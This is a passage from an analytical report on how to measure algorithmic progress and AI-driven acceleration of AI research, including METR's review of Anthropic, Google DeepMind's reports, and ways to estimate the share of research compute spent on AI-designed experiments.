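The advantage grows because the transformer makes better use of extra compute. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to *F*^(−*p*) for the old design and *F*^(−*q*) for the new one. Setting the two losses equal shows that the gain is proportional to

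*F*^(1 − *p*/*q*)

where *F* is the compute given to the old design. If *p* and *q* are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If *q* is larger, the gain rises whenever companies build bigger models, even if nobody has invented anything since.

Gundlach and colleagues think this explains most of the measured progress. Extending their results to 2023 training budgets, they could account for a total gain of 3,360x since the LSTM. The switch to transformers contributed 352x, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed 3.7x. Both gains depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The other changes they tested, such as better optimisers, helped about equally at every scale but together contributed less than 10x. For someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress might have brought a gain of just 20x.

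The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether there seems to be any progress at all. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same kind of modern transformer every year, each time with more compute. Its efficiency gain would grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but would stay at 2x when measured against an ordinary transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how this can lead people to mistake the growing benefit of one old invention for a steady stream of new ones.

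These totals rely on a long extrapolation, since the largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters. Ho also points out that capabilities improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

Scale also matters for judging what AI agents find. Agents can run thousands of experiments only if the models are small, and some tricks that work on small models fail on large ones. Keller Jordan, who created the speedrun, has warned that some of its innovations are unlikely to scale. Other methods may help only at large scale, so agents limited to small experiments could discard them.

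### Better data and performance ceilings

Some of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) compares Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with the later Qwen3, trained on vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions meant to improve its benchmark results. He thinks Llama 2 would probably beat Qwen3 easily on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. A compute saving measured on benchmarks may therefore overstate the saving on the work people want done.

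Distillation can inflate the number further. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. The usual calculation would give a gain of more than 30x because it leaves out BERT's training compute. Such a gain helps a company catch up with existing performance, but it does not show that the company could build a better model than the original with the same compute.

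Opinions differ on how much to discount for this. One commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, discussing Scher's estimate, found it believable that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 16x to 26x per year. The commenter thought true catch-up progress was slower than that but faster than 3x per year.

Savings at a fixed level also leave out progress beyond that level. Chan and colleagues give the example of a benchmark on which a score of 50% takes less compute to reach every year while the best score stays at 75%. Conversely, a new method can make something possible for the first time without registering as a saving. Hernandez and Brown counted no saving for the invention of AlexNet, because no earlier system had reached its accuracy and so there was no earlier compute figure to compare. They suspected that such firsts account for more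 progress than the savings that follow.

### Who found the saving

The size of a compute saving doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI found it, or on how much compute the search took. Claude Code's record in Prime Intellect's two-week speedrun experiment, for example, was a 1.02x gain over the best human record, and that figure doesn't count the thousands of training runs used in the search.

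A company's yearly gain of 4x could come from a researcher's idea, an AI-designed experiment, or examples written by paid experts. AI could plausibly contribute a lot to improving training data. Patel and Han report that Ryan Greenblatt thinks automated researchers could have found many past improvements in training data just by trying different datasets and measuring the results.

Dividing the credit would be difficult even with a record of who proposed each change. The separate gains from the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested multiply to 21.7x, but using all the changes together gave a gain of 7.9x. If people had found half of those changes and AI the other half, each side's share would depend on whose changes the company counted first.

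## Has progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

Most of the public evidence on whether AI research has sped up concerns Anthropic. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the earlier trend. In November METR concluded from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Google DeepMind also uses AI to write most of its code, but in October it reported no significant acceleration.

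### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after it released Claude Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the rise in index score between them into a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The rise corresponded to 2.86 doublings of Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours, which gives Mythos Preview a time horizon of 12 × 2^2.86, or about 87 hours.

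This figure was converted from the index, not measured on real tasks. In Anthropic's more direct tests, Mythos Preview completed two out of three AI R&D tasks that would take more than 40 hours.

However, one model is weak evidence of a trend. Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump could be a fluke, or that Anthropic could have been behind on the ECI and caught up. Mythos Preview also cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger and is some evidence of an unusually large training run.

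Redwood Research called the evidence of acceleration from Mythos Preview extremely limited. It urged Anthropic to publish the modelling behind its conclusions, even informally, or to let outsiders review it in private.

### What METR could see

METR's assessment, published on 5 November, was much closer to this kind of review. According to Bot Mutiny, the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. METR held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, headcount, AI usage and staff surveys. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic provided its own analyses of the speed-up, forecasts for a future model, and measurements from pretraining (the first, largest stage of training, on text) and reinforcement learning (later training that rewards successful attempts at tasks).

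Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

Anthropic also had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and used it to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even the unredacted version might not have settled the question for readers, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

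METR based its headline judgement, a pace of about 2 with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3, on both this hidden evidence and benchmarks. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. News coverage sometimes left out this condition. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

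### How to estimate a change of slope

The public part of METR's case rests on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. To look for an acceleration in an index like this, an analyst can plot each model's score against its date and fit a line with one bend in it:

score = *a* + *m* × *t* + *d* × max(0, *t* − *B*)

*t* is the date in years and *B* is the break date, where the line may bend. The last term is zero before the break, so the score rises by *m* points a year before the break and by *m* + *d* points a year after it. The acceleration is the ratio of the second rate to the first, (*m* + *d*)/*m*.

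Using a trend line with a break in October 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after the break as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They gained about 29 points a year after the break, which implies about 15 points a year before it.

Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR also tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, which gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9. These assumptions matter because an index has no natural unit. If the scale is stretched at the top, where the newest models are, recent progress looks faster. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer 1.9 to a much smaller or larger number.

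When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. In that case, their scores would be misleading, and 1.9 could be the better estimate for Anthropic.

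EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) mentions the possibility that Anthropic's recent models are overfitted to the benchmarks, meaning that they do better on them than on similar work. In that case, the estimate for Anthropic is too high rather than too low.

### A jump or a lasting change

A single jump can easily look like a change in slope, especially if the break date is close to the jump. For example, a company's score might rise by a steady 15 points a year, except that one unusually large model adds an extra 8 points at once halfway through the latest year.

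- With a break at the start of that year, the company has gained 23 points in the year since, or 1.5 times its old pace.
- With a break just before the jump, it has gained 15.5 points in six months. That is 31 points a year, and the pace seems to have doubled.

A year later, if there has been no second jump, the gain since the earlier break is 38 points in two years. The acceleration has shrunk to about 1.3 and will keep shrinking. (These calculations use only the total gain. A fitted line would give slightly different numbers.)

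Choosing the break date from the data can also make the result look more certain than it is. Scores always scatter a little around a trend, so an analyst who looks for the date where the points bend most will usually find some bend. An interval calculated as if the date had been fixed in advance is too narrow.

The measured acceleration also depends on the period before the break. If the imaginary company had slowed to 10 points a year shortly before the break, a return to its usual 15 would look like a 1.5-fold acceleration. Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, and METR acknowledged that this could make the later increase look larger than it was.

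Later models help distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change in the rate of progress, but many of Anthropic's later models were unreleased when METR made its assessment. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could reasonably have concluded that progress jumped at Mythos but otherwise continued at the same rate. The unreleased models' scores rule this out, because they kept rising faster than the old trend.

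They don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller change of slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, used Claude to redraw METR's graph under several assumptions. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the data quite well. On this reading, progress has sped up, but part of the 1.9 comes from a single large model.

For unreleased models, METR had the date when each became available to most Anthropic employees. Dating older models by their public release and newer ones by their internal release would make the newer ones appear too early and the slope too steep. In METR's graph, two unreleased models share their dates with public ones, and dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same model. The scores in each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new pace, so the two unreleased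 models cannot have changed the result much.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had been publishing its own assessments since before Mythos Preview. In May, METR found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Besides the problems with the staff survey, the report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

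In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", but it was less sure in the private version. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration factor of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

This distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models were low as of 15 July, but concluded that the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

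Anthropic's later estimates did not rise steadily. According to Mowshowitz, the company's report on Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before his November article, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The report on its smaller Haiku model gave about 1.7, and adding further internal models brought the figure to 1.9. Since METR had already calculated 1.97 from the August figures, the differences probably reflect the choice of models and methods at least as much as any change in Anthropic's pace.

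Even so, many well-informed people had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### Why METR credits AI with about 80%

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. In the index formula from the previous section, the score rises with the logarithm of training compute, so if compute grows by the same factor every year, it adds the same number of points every year and causes no acceleration.

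Compute can cause a speed-up only if it grows by a larger factor than before. Suppose that half of Anthropic's earlier gain of 15 points a year came from better methods and half from compute growing 4x a year. If methods kept contributing 7.5 points, compute would have to contribute 21.5 to bring the total to 29, which would require it to grow by more than 50x a year. METR had Anthropic's internal figures for training compute, and such a change would have been hard to miss in them.

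This leaves other explanations, including new training methods, better data, more staff, and help from AI. METR had no decisive evidence for choosing between them, and Anthropic's employees disagreed on how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

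The staff polls added little evidence. They were informal emoji votes on Slack, the company's chat system, about how fast people did their own work. Their average of about 12 is also hard to connect to a doubling of progress without further assumptions.

METR's figure of about 80% is therefore a judgement, not a calculation. METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026. AI was mainly helping people do research. Staff described early signs of more independent work, but EconoTimes notes that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks on their own.

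Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the speed-up due to AI at about 1.7. Treating the 80% as a share of the acceleration in logarithmic terms gives this figure, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Even if the 80% were exactly right, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the pace would give an AI speed-up anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, nevertheless changed their forecasts considerably. They calculate that a speed-up of 1.7 puts Anthropic five months ahead of that scenario. All of them now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers it would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress by much.

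### Research compute as a rival explanation

METR excludes training compute, but not the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this research compute must have grown as well. If AI helps researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips.

Tadepalli combines labour and research compute with Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which Kwa also used. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive and Anthropic also multiplies their compute by *K*, progress speeds up by

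*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

In logarithmic terms, AI directly contributes 55% of this and the extra compute contributes 45%. Applying the split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. If the pace doubled, AI itself would then account for a speed-up of only 2^0.44, or about 1.36 times.

Some of METR's interviews fit this argument. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by Claude about Tadepalli's post, quotes a researcher who said the bottleneck had shifted from code to ideas and compute. However, METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute for the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks this is only because Anthropic can keep adding compute.

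The weakest assumption is that each additional unit of compute costs the same. Anthropic has to buy extra chips or take them away from training and customers, and either may become more expensive as it needs more chips. Anthropic would then add less compute, and more of the credit would go to AI. According to Barlark, AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5x each time compute doubled. Tadepalli also infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the actual growth could have been smaller.

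Much of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic adds compute because AI has made it more useful. Without AI, the company would have had neither the faster researchers nor the reason to buy them so many chips, so AI would still be responsible for the whole 80%. But 44% is the better guide to how fast Anthropic would go with AI and no additional research compute, a case Tadepalli cares about because a government could restrict research compute.

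### A late benefit from reasoning models

Another explanation is that Anthropic sped up for the same reason OpenAI had a year earlier. Epoch AI had traced an industry-wide acceleration in 2024 to reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist responds to METR's assessment by pointing out that this was really an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then led the ECI. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible even in the public index.

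Each company seems to have doubled its pace of improvement only once. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, one might expect the industry's best models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic's doubling might instead be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which arrived later there than at OpenAI.

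This would also help explain why the estimate is lower when all developers are included. OpenAI's acceleration came early in METR's reference period (March 2024 to October 2025), so adding its models makes the earlier slope steeper and the change after October 2025 look smaller.

The timing is a problem for METR's account but doesn't rule it out. METR thinks other factors caused much of the faster progress in late 2025 and AI caused most of it a year later. Unless the pace rose during that year, those other factors must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line after the break, although the public data are sparse. A company may well exhaust the easy gains from a new training method within a year, but it would be a coincidence for AI to make up the difference so closely. METR also had non-public evidence, some of which may bear on this.

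If Anthropic's progress sped up because of a delayed benefit from reasoning, its slope should stay steady at the new rate or fall again as the gains run out. If AI is the cause, the slope should get steeper as the models improve, and OpenAI's slope should rise a second time, since its researchers use coding agents too.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the first Gemini 4 model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning across the research process as a whole. It also found that AI is automating some parts of the process while people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) adds that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

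Google DeepMind found this despite using AI heavily. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

However, in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress and faster release schedule. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next versions of Gemini. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) points out that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself.

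Both statements could be true, although the second seems to reverse the first within six weeks. Suppose better methods are getting harder to find, and without AI a company's pace on the index would have dropped from 15 points a year to 10. If AI adds 5 points, it is responsible for a third of the progress, which most people would call a major factor. But the index still rises by 15 points a year, so progress has not accelerated.

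The same reasoning applies to METR's 80%. If Anthropic's pace would have fallen without AI, AI could account for more than the entire increase over the old pace. A comparison with the past can therefore underestimate AI's contribution, by an amount that depends on how fast the company would have improved without AI, which nobody can observe.

A faster release schedule also doesn't necessarily mean that capability is rising faster. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they balanced speed and depth differently, so each may not have been an improvement on the last. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the acceleration in these accounts of the interview, so the interview is weaker evidence than the report.

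Google DeepMind's report doesn't contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic either. The companies use different indexes and started from different trends, and Anthropic may have had more catching up to do. Outsiders had detailed access to the data behind Anthropic's figure, while Google DeepMind assessed itself when it found no acceleration. The report is stronger evidence against inferring an acceleration directly from the amount of code AI writes, because AI wrote a great deal of code at Google DeepMind and the company's index showed no acceleration.

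That may be partly because the AI-written code is so recent. The share of Google DeepMind's code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. Argon, released in October, depends on research and training from the preceding months, so it could have benefited from only part of this increase. If AI-written code caused Anthropic's speedup, Google DeepMind's index should start to rise faster with the models it develops after September.

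## What share of research compute runs experiments designed by AI

AI companies usually have more ideas than they have chips to test them, so who chooses and designs the experiments that are run may reveal more about automation than who writes the code. As of early December 2026, no company was known to have published the share of its research compute that runs AI-designed experiments, under any clear definition of "AI-designed". Anthropic has published a related figure of about 12%, but it is unclear what that figure covers.

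### Tagging each job

Companies run computing jobs on clusters, which are large groups of connected chips. To measure the share, a company would first tag each job by purpose. Chan and colleagues suggest categories that include pre-training, post-training, experiments, evaluation, internal inference and customer use. Research compute is everything except customer use and inference for non-research staff, such as lawyers and marketers. Chips differ in speed, so *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes converting all chip time into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100.

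Dean and Larsen propose a log for verifying a slowdown in AI development, but it would also help to measure automation. For each research job, it would record the owner, the code and data, the chip-hours and any agent that started the job. Entries for internal inference would point to any research jobs that the inference launched. An analyst could then trace an experiment back to the conversation in which a person or a model proposed it.

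That conversation matters because whoever starts a job may not have designed it. An agent may launch a run that a researcher fully specified, or a researcher may launch one that a model suggested earlier. So each experiment needs three more tags, recording who chose the question, the method and the settings.

The question is the hardest of these to tag. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose this problem and the scoring rules, and the agents proposed hypotheses and designed every experiment. If "the question" means the overall problem, people chose it for every experiment, but if it means the hypothesis behind each experiment, the agents did. The second reading is closer to how scientists credit each other, since a junior researcher who works out what to test within a supervisor's broad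 problem usually gets credit for the idea. Either rule could work, but a company that switched from one to the other could report a large rise in automation even if its research hadn't changed.

Ordinary search programs have automatically tried out combinations of experiment settings for years. A company that counted those experiments as AI-designed would overstate how much had changed recently.

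Chan and colleagues suggest using one classifier to tag cluster jobs and another to tag conversations with internal agents. People could then check a random sample of jobs instead of reading every log. Each job's chance of selection would be proportional to its compute, which is how Dean and Larsen would select projects for companies to describe publicly. If 20% of experiment compute went to AI-conceived experiments, a sample of 400 jobs would usually give an estimate within about 4 percentage points of the true share. This assumes the checkers can tell whose idea each experiment was. A researcher who has discussed an idea with a model for an hour may not know, so the tags should probably include "both".

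### One month, six answers

Suppose that a company uses 100 units of research compute in a month, and 25 of them run experiments:

- 5 units run experiments that AI conceived. It also chose the methods and settings.
- 10 units run experiments that AI designed to test a human's hypothesis.
- 10 units run experiments that humans designed.

Suppose also that there are 500 small runs for AI-conceived experiments, 400 somewhat larger runs for AI-designed tests of human hypotheses, and 100 much larger runs for human-designed experiments.

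| AI's share of | If AI must choose the question | If AI need only choose the method |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute | 5 of 25, or 20% | 15 of 25, or 60% |
| All research compute | 5 of 100, or 5% | 15 of 100, or 15% |
| Experimental runs | 500 of 1,000, or 50% | 900 of 1,000, or 90% |

The company could truthfully report any of these numbers. If AI also chose the settings for 6 of the 10 units of human-designed experiments, the loosest definition would give 21 of 25 units, or 84% of experiment compute.

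Counting runs gives AI a higher share in this example because its runs are assumed to be smaller. That assumption is realistic for agents that try many variants using little compute on each. The agents in Prime Intellect's two-week speedrun experiment used an average of only about 1.4 chip-hours per run. Epoch AI's low-end estimate for the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 40,000 chips for 90 days, or 86 million chip-hours. A count of runs would give one of those agent runs the same weight as the GPT-4.5 run.

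Counting compute has the opposite problem, because some valuable research needs very little of it. Anthropic's agents used about $18,000 of compute in the April project, less than 1/200,000 of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates the company spent on R&D compute in 2025. AI could design every experiment in dozens of such projects without noticeably changing its share of the company's research compute.

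Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to slow AI progress by restricting compute, and they treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This makes sense for their purpose, but someone measuring automation can't ignore those activities, because choosing a research question is one of them.

AI's share of all research compute also depends on how much compute the company uses for other work. Suppose the company starts a huge training run the next month and its research compute doubles to 200 units, while the experiments stay the same. AI's share of all research compute falls from 5% to 2.5%, or from 15% to 7.5%, although AI does as much as before. Its share of experiment compute stays at 20% or 60%, so that share is better for tracking one company over time. None of these shares measures the quality of the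 experiments.

### Internal inference and capital share

Chan and colleagues propose two metrics that a company could calculate without knowing who designed each experiment. One is the distribution of compute (#12), particularly whether internal inference is growing relative to inference for customers. A growing company will use more of both, so comparing them helps separate automation from growth.

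But the ratio can rise when automation doesn't. A company that uses 10 units of compute for internal inference and 40 for customers has a ratio of 0.25. If customer inference falls to 25 units, because customers leave or the company finds a way to serve them with less compute, the ratio becomes 0.4. The ratio can also fall as agents take over research, if their work doubles internal inference while customer inference triples.

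Definitions can also cause a rise. Dean and Larsen count the compute for a model's practice attempts during reinforcement learning as internal inference, together with the compute for coding agents. Under this rule, a company that moved compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning would report more internal inference even if its researchers never used an agent. Another company might count the practice attempts as post-training, so comparing the two would be misleading.

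The second metric is the capital share of AI R&D spending (#13):

capital share = 100 × (compute costs for R&D) / (total R&D spending on labour, compute and everything else)

If AI replaces human labour, compute should take a larger share of the R&D budget. Companies have the accounts needed to calculate this capital share, but outsiders can only estimate it. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total spending in 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for serving customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff, offices, sales and everything else. If all of that went to R&D, the capital share was 4.1/7.0, or 59%. If only half did, it was 74%. The true share was therefore at least 59%, assuming the figures are right. They come from press reports of the company's own projections near the end of the year.

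One large training run can raise the capital share a lot without any automation. If a company spends $4 billion on R&D compute and $1 billion on its researchers, its capital share is 80%. If it triples its compute to train a bigger model and the researchers work as before, the share rises to 92%. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to a similar increase, with about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, although this includes compute for customers. Higher chip prices or wasteful use of chips would also raise the capital share.

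The capital share could fall as automation increases. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable until automation is complete, because AI makes the remaining people more productive. If the company with the 80% share had to double its researchers' pay to keep them, its share would drop to 67%.

### What outsiders know about OpenAI's compute

Epoch AI has made the most detailed public estimate of how a leading company divides its compute, using press reports about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The reported figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, and so estimated that OpenAI used $2 billion worth of research compute in 2024. It combined training and research into $5 billion of R&D compute because nobody outside OpenAI knows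 how the company separates the two.

Epoch AI estimated how much R&D compute went to the final training runs of released models by working out the cost of each run. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price per chip. For example, 65,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour each, figures well within Epoch AI's ranges, would cost about $370 million. Epoch AI estimated that all the final runs together cost about $500 million, or roughly 10% of spending on R&D compute. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and other R&D.

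Experiments may therefore take a much larger part of research compute than the 25% in the example. If they took 60 units out of 100, and AI's share of experiment compute stayed at 20% or 60%, AI's share of all research compute would be 12% or 36% instead of 5% or 15%. To calculate one share from the other, you need to know how much of its research compute the company uses for experiments.

The estimate also relies on projections for the last months of 2024, because the reports behind it came from documents that investors saw in September of that year. Its $1.8 billion for inference probably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. It has no separate figure for internal inference, so it can't provide the ratio that Chan and colleagues want.

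Figures for compute spending don't show who designed the experiments. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, but the growth could have gone to human-designed experiments, AI-designed ones or larger training runs. More recent breakdowns are hard to make because companies treat compute data as highly sensitive, and many stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular, audited reports that would make public how companies divide their compute by purpose. To show AI's share of the experiments, the reports would also need to label which ones AI designed.

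### What Anthropic has published

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced measures of how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August.

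For the first measure, Anthropic used Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from 0 to 5. Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. At level 4, a person still makes the general request and approves the result. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together. None of the measured work had reached level 5, full autonomy.

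Anthropic calculated these figures from about 15,000 tasks found in samples of internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude judge assigned the automation levels.

The 26% is a share of work, including tasks that aren't experiments, so it can't be converted into a share of compute. When Claude leads an experiment, the definition of level 4 suggests that it chooses the method and settings but that the question often comes from a person. One employee Anthropic quoted in June described a similar division of labour, in which people have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times as fast as before. If this one person's impression is typical, most of Anthropic's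 AI-designed experiments belong in the middle group of the worked example, where AI designs tests of human hypotheses.

The rise from less than 1% to 26% in six months may also look more sudden than it was. At least 64% of the work was already at level 3 in August, one level below the cutoff. If many tasks were close to that cutoff, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved many of them across it. A slightly stricter or more lenient judge could also have changed which side many tasks fell on, and the judge was Claude, rating its own company's use of Claude.

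EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work accounted for about 6% of AI R&D compute and "AI-driven research and development" for about 12%. The 12% might cover all the experiments that AI designed, which would make it the share in question, but it might instead cover the compute that the research agents themselves ran on, or both together. Anthropic also discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, but this doesn't show what the 12% covers, because agents need compute both to think and to run experiments.

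The definition of "AI-driven research" could change the figure a lot. If the agents in the worked example used 8 units of internal inference to plan experiments and read the results, the term could mean those 8 units, the 15 units that ran AI-designed experiments, or all 23. It could mean as few as 5 units if only AI-conceived experiments counted.

IT之家 also reports Anthropic's caution that the 6% for safety doesn't directly represent the effort put into safety research, which usually needs much less compute than training frontier models. The same caution applies to the 12%. If agents mostly run small experiments, their share of the research could be much larger than their share of the compute.

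### Extending the trend

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. He notes that other methods give similar dates.

The dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. The estimates here use only the February and August figures and treat "less than 1%" as 1%. A straight line through the two figures reaches 50% in February 2027 and 90% around the end of November 2027. Automation might instead follow an S-shaped curve, where the odds (the share of work that Claude leads divided by the share it doesn't) grow by a constant factor each month. The odds grew about 35-fold between February and August, and at that rate Claude would lead 50% of the work by October 2026 and 90% around the end of January 2027. Todd's date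 of mid-2027 falls between the two dates for 90%.

Both curves depend on the remaining work being no harder to automate than the trend implies. Growth could slow well before 90% if Claude has taken the easiest tasks first. The index could also miss new kinds of human work if Anthropic kept using a list of tasks from July 2026. Anthropic expects its figures to change if AI companies coordinate to slow down.

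Even if Todd is right about mid-2027, Claude might still not choose what to study. At level 4, a person can still supply the general request, so AI could lead nearly all the work while the share of compute spent on experiments conceived by AI stayed small. Nearly full automation by the end of 2027 would require Claude to choose what to study as well.

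## Are AI's research ideas as good as researchers' own?

To lead research without people supplying the questions, AI would need research judgement, which researchers often call research taste. This is skill in choosing which questions and experiments are worth the compute. Measuring it requires judging ideas separately from their execution, because a good idea can fail if it is carried out badly.

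In the largest experiment comparing AI's research ideas with researchers' own, reviewers preferred a 2024 model's ideas as written proposals, but the preference disappeared once researchers had carried the ideas out. The best current model can beat experts at choosing experiments if the problem is fixed and every result gets a score. There is much less evidence that AI chooses good problems.

### Ideas on paper

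For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of AI that deals with text) for one idea each on a choice of seven topics, such as coding or factual accuracy. Every idea had to be a new way of prompting a model, so that others could test it later without much hardware. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers scored them without knowing which came from AI.

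The AI ideas scored 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that was significant in three statistical tests. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 to 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 to 4.68), but both differences could be due to chance.

The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 researchers, 37 came up with their idea during the study, and on average the full group ranked their ideas in the top 43% of their past ideas. A company without enough chips to test all its ideas would mostly pursue better ones than these.

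Scores for proposals are also unreliable. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half and compared which ideas each half ranked near the top and bottom, the halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The same calculation gave 71.9% for papers submitted to a major AI conference, whose reviewers could see experimental results. The overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting an idea seemed (0.85) and barely with its feasibility (0.10).

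### The same ideas after execution

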